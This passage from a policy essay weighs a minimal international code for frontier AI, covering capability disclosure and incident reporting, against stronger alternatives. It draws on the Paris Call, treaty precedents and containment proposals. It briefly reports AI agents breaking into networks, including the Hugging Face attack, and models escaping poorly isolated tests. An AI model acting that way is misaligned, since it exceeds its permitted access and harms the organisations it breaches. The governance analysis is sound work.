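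That conclusion needs a further step, because most frontier developers work in the United States or China, so two governments could control most of the risk at its source. A strict law in one large market might also protect everyone else. According to El Cronista's *UN*, a report on a September 2026 conference, training a frontier model costs so much that companies will not build a version for each jurisdiction and will adopt the strictest standard everywhere. At the conference, California state senator Jerry McNerney defended his state's laws and the EU's as pioneering.

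This probably works for features of the model itself, such as its refusals, but less well for information. Australians can read a system card that a company publishes to satisfy California law, but a confidential incident report to California does not reach the Australian government. The argument for an international code is therefore stronger for incidents than for capabilities.

Another drawback of relying on a developer's home government is that it may act without consulting anyone. In June 2026, a US directive forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute fed European distrust of American dominance in AI.

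### What developers know and others don't

A speaker in a United Nations transcript describes an "evidence gap" about what advanced models can do in cyberattacks, and argues that no single country or organisation can close it. Developers hold much of the missing evidence because they test the models first and keep the logs.

But outsiders sometimes learn of an incident before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. El Cronista reports that independent researchers, not the companies, discovered the breaches in Australia's public healthcare system. Victims and researchers who see the damage, though, may be unable to tell which model caused it or whether that model is still active elsewhere.

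Developers may also exaggerate a model's dangers, since frightening claims help advertise it. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* refers to companies' "cryptic warnings" about their own models and suggests that the Paris Call's standard format would make them clearer. The format could do so if it asked for test results and methods, but developers could still exaggerate if it had room only for general statements.

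### What governments have accepted so far

The United States has rejected international control of AI. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Yet his administration has agreed to a channel with China for AI incidents, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions that led to the Paris Call. According to ABC Color, one of the participants' three priorities was common standards for assessing and communicating serious incidents.

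China signed the broad statement of February 2025 that the United States refused to sign. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that China saw an opportunity to lead. China has not signed the Paris Call. Xi Jinping wants China and the United States to coordinate on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. But three days before he met Trump in November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. China has little reason to tell Washington what its developers' models can do while those developers are being cut off from chips, though it still has a reason to want a warning when an American AI agent enters a Chinese network.

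The EU already has binding rules in the AI Act, which its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October was sufficient to deal with risks from rogue AI systems. The European Commission nevertheless joined the September call for control of frontier models. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that no official EU representative was on the list of participants in the Paris discussions. The EU might support an international code mainly to spread its own approach. Macron openly wants this, promising in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) to push for European regulation and for the Americans, Canadians and others to follow.

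Several of the states behind the Paris Call want more than a minimal code. Finland and Norway, which led the September call, want UN members to explore creating an international institution. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants the United States, China, France and Canada to regulate AI together, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. He has also discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. But when reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading these efforts, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, Karadeglija reported. Japan, by contrast, wants states to remain free to monitor models in their own ways.

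The 2025 statement is evidence against the idea that a less demanding text will attract more signatures. Its priorities include making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Prime Minister's Office, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). Olson thought such goals vague, yet the United States would not sign. Britain said it refused because the text lacked practical clarity and did not sufficiently address national security, which amounts to saying the text was too weak. ICT4Peace wondered whether the real reason was a wish to stay close to Washington.

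Supporters of a minimal code can reply that the 2025 statement committed governments to little but covered many subjects, including energy, jobs and help for developing countries. Each subject gave governments another reason to refuse, so a code with only two duties would give them fewer.

Still, the premise is too strong. The United States and China have both agreed to exchange some information about incidents, but neither has agreed to disclose capabilities to other states. Google, Meta and China's Zhipu also signed the same text at Seoul on a different subject, promising to set their own risk thresholds. Incident reporting seems to have the best chance of wide agreement now, and disclosure may have to start with a smaller group.

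### What the missing developers cost

The Paris Call covers only some frontier AI developers, as it doesn't include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. BetaKit questions how effective it can be without broader support, especially from the two countries leading in AI.

The problem is worst when nobody knows whose model is responsible for an attack. Suppose a hospital in Norway finds an AI agent in its network, and the authority asks every signatory to check the agent's account names against its logs. If none of them finds a match, the agent could belong to any company that hasn't signed, or to a criminal using an open-weight model. The authority has narrowed the search but still doesn't know whom to ask to stop the attack.

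Signatories may also lose customers to rivals that don't disclose their incidents. That would give other companies less reason to join the code and signatories a reason to interpret their duties narrowly.

Laws in California and the EU require Google and Meta to make some of the same reports, which reduces the damage. But Canada and Norway would still have to rely on whatever the companies publish.

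### Depth against participation

In their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had observed that states usually comply with treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answered that many treaties are shallow, so complying with them is easy. A deeper agreement makes cheating more tempting and enforcement more necessary.

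They also suggested that a small group of committed states can agree on more than a large group, because it leaves out the states most likely to cheat. They did not claim to have shown that states face this trade-off. For a code on AI, the choice would be between a weak text that every developer signs and a strong one that only some accept.

The choice between a weak code and a strong one depends on how many developers join each and what share of their incidents it prevents. In an invented example, ten developers together cause 100 serious incidents a year. A weak code covers all ten and prevents 20% of their incidents. A strong code prevents 60% of its members' incidents, but only five developers join.

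| Situation | Incidents prevented by the weak code | Incidents prevented by the strong code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every developer causes 10 incidents | 20 | 30 |
| As above, but customers move to the five outsiders, which then cause 3 more incidents each | 20 | 15 |
| The five that join are the careful ones, with 4 incidents each against 16 for the others | 20 | 12 |
| Every developer causes 10 incidents, and the outsiders copy enough of the strong code to prevent 30% of theirs | 20 | 45 |

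The strong code does better in the first case, although it covers half as many companies. It does worse if risky business moves elsewhere or if the worst offenders stay out. It does much better if outsiders copy it, as the speakers in New York expected companies to do.

It is hard to say which row is closest to reality. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Call and have more thorough safety frameworks than most rivals, which suggests that the careful companies joined. But OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so a thorough framework may not mean fewer incidents.

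The numbers also don't measure depth, or how much a code changes what companies would have done anyway. If the five companies in the first row would have prevented 20 of their 30 incidents without any code, the strong code accounts for only ten. The weak code would need the same correction, and companies may already do most of what it requires.

Governments can combine the weak and strong codes. If all ten developers accept the weak code and five also accept the strong one, they prevent 40 incidents in the first situation. But some of the five might settle for the weak code once it exists. If two did, the developers would prevent 32 incidents, still more than with the strong code alone. If three did, they would prevent only 28, fewer than if the weak code had never been introduced. A basic code should therefore make its stricter tier attractive, for example by giving that tier's members earlier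 warnings or by letting governments favour them as suppliers.

### Whether disclosure and reporting reduce harm

One objection is that the two duties do not reduce harm by themselves, because a developer can report a danger and then carry on. Stanciuc points out that the Paris Call contains no shared risk limits, and reports CeSIA's view that it lacks enforcement power. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, CeSIA had already called for common red lines and a way to verify them, in place of voluntary principles that it expects companies to abandon, circumvent or ignore.

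Under a code that requires disclosure but sets no limits, a developer could fully disclose that its model can attack critical infrastructure, release it the next day and still be in full compliance. The disclosure might even protect the developer from criticism, because it had warned everyone.

The two duties can still reduce harm if somebody acts on the information. A supplier that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, and a software maintainer that learns of a flaw can fix it. Neither step requires a limit on the model. There is also some evidence from laws that require companies to tell people about data breaches. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they adopted such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The effect was small, and it came from binding laws.

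A larger change followed a 1986 American law that made factories report their releases of toxic chemicals, which the government then published. Reported releases of the chemicals originally covered fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though some of the fall came from other environmental laws and from changes in how factories estimated their releases. Factories also had specific releases to reduce, whereas an AI developer that discloses a dangerous capability often can't remove it without making the model less useful.

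Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". The call as written names no authority, so his objection applies to it. A minimal code could meet part of his objection by naming an authority and requiring it to reply to each report, but giving that authority the power to punish anyone would take a law.

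The premise therefore holds better for incident reports, which can help victims within hours. Capability disclosures reduce harm mainly when a government has the power to respond or when defenders have time to prepare. CeSIA is right that neither duty can stop a developer from releasing a model that everyone else considers too dangerous.

### Whether a thin agreement blocks a stronger one

The most encouraging precedent concerns the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and exchange information, but set no limits on the chemicals that destroy it. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened this to a complete phase-out in industrial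 countries by 1996. Every UN member has since joined the protocol.

The 1992 climate convention began in much the same way, with duties to report emissions but no binding limits. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added limits for industrial countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1992.

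The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a cautionary example closer to AI. It bans the weapons but has no inspections. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, which roughly correspond to duties to disclose dangers and report incidents. In most years fewer than half have filed a report. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, and later talks have made little progress.

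The ozone agreement had several advantages. Only a few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell substitutes. The agreement restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members. Members could also tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. Frontier AI also has few producers. But it is more like coal and oil in that the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for, so no company can offer a harmless substitute.

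This history doesn't show that starting with minimal rules prevents stronger ones later. Climate policy stalled mainly because cutting emissions was expensive, and a stricter treaty in 1992 would probably have had fewer members. But a weak code could still hinder stronger rules, because companies can cite it to argue that a law is unnecessary and politicians can claim that they have dealt with the problem. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Olson that ambiguous pledges like those of February 2025 were "a step backwards".

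Drafters can reduce this danger by stating in the code that national laws may go further, setting a date for its first review, and letting a majority revise the tests that trigger disclosure. Those tests would also help anyone who later wanted limits on release, because governments that agree on how to recognise a model that can attack hardened systems unaided have settled one of the hardest questions in a rule about when to release it.

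### A body for containment and incidents

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of significant security incidents. According to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, they want developers to report every containment failure and the body to eventually make the reports public. They also want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, without waiting for governments to set up the body.

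The registry would serve much the same purpose as the incident duty in a minimal code. The containment standard goes further and is a strong candidate for the first addition, because many of the break-ins of 2026 began in badly isolated tests. Proper isolation could have prevented those break-ins, whereas under a reporting rule the victims would have learned of them sooner. But isolation does little to prevent misuse after release, when customers want a model with internet access.

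Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk. He may be right about the cause, but a technical standard can prevent engineering failures.

Canada's proposed board would do more than the scientists' body. According to BetaKit, it would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and handle incident reports. Trump's speech to the UN suggests that the United States would refuse to join.

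### Framework conventions and conditional limits

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out general duties and leaves precise limits to later protocols, as the Vienna Convention did. It would give a code a secretariat, regular meetings and a legal basis that a new government could not quietly remove. It would also take longer, because treaties usually need ratification by each state, which in the United States normally means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The nuclear notification convention took effect within about a month of its adoption, but only after the Chernobyl accident.

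Other proposals would set limits from the start. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures and experts backed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, such as launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human involvement. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*, describes one possible path: countries draft the red lines, scientists publish standards for checking them, international forums endorse them, and states negotiate a treaty. The Paris Call, issued less than two months before the deadline, contained no red lines.

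In 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A government can accept such a treaty without believing that the danger is near, because developers would have to stop only if the audits found an unacceptable risk.

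However, the parties would have to trust the people who decide whether the condition has been met. The United States would be giving foreign experts a say over its most valuable companies, and China would face the same problem with its own. Inspectors would also need to know about every large training run, including secret ones. CeSIA thinks an AI agency could borrow some verification methods from the IAEA, although it accepts that data centres and nuclear plants are very different. A minimal code would be far easier to sign, but it would leave the decision to stop with the developer.

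### Existing law and national leadership

Virkkunen's view that the AI Act is sufficient has some merit, because the Act is binding, is backed by a regulator and fines, and already applies to any developer that sells frontier models in the EU. A new code could also distract officials from enforcing it. But the Act may not have required anyone to report the break-ins of 2026, and it doesn't oblige a developer to warn a victim's government outside the EU. Amending its definition of a serious incident would solve the reporting problem for Europe but wouldn't create a duty to warn governments elsewhere.

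Vance worries that rules will cause a country to lose its lead. Olson found this unconvincing in 2025, since American companies already dominated the industry and the text Vance objected to was not very strict. Canada sees no conflict between rules and support for its own AI industry. Shortly before it signed the Paris Call, its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed.

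A more serious version of the concern is that a disclosure could reveal to a rival government which capabilities are within reach, and a mandatory pause could let that rival catch up. Confidential reporting addresses the first risk only as far as the countries receiving the reports can keep them secret. The risk of delay applies to conditional limits and, to a lesser extent, to containment standards. It barely applies to a minimal code, because a developer can continue training while it writes its report.
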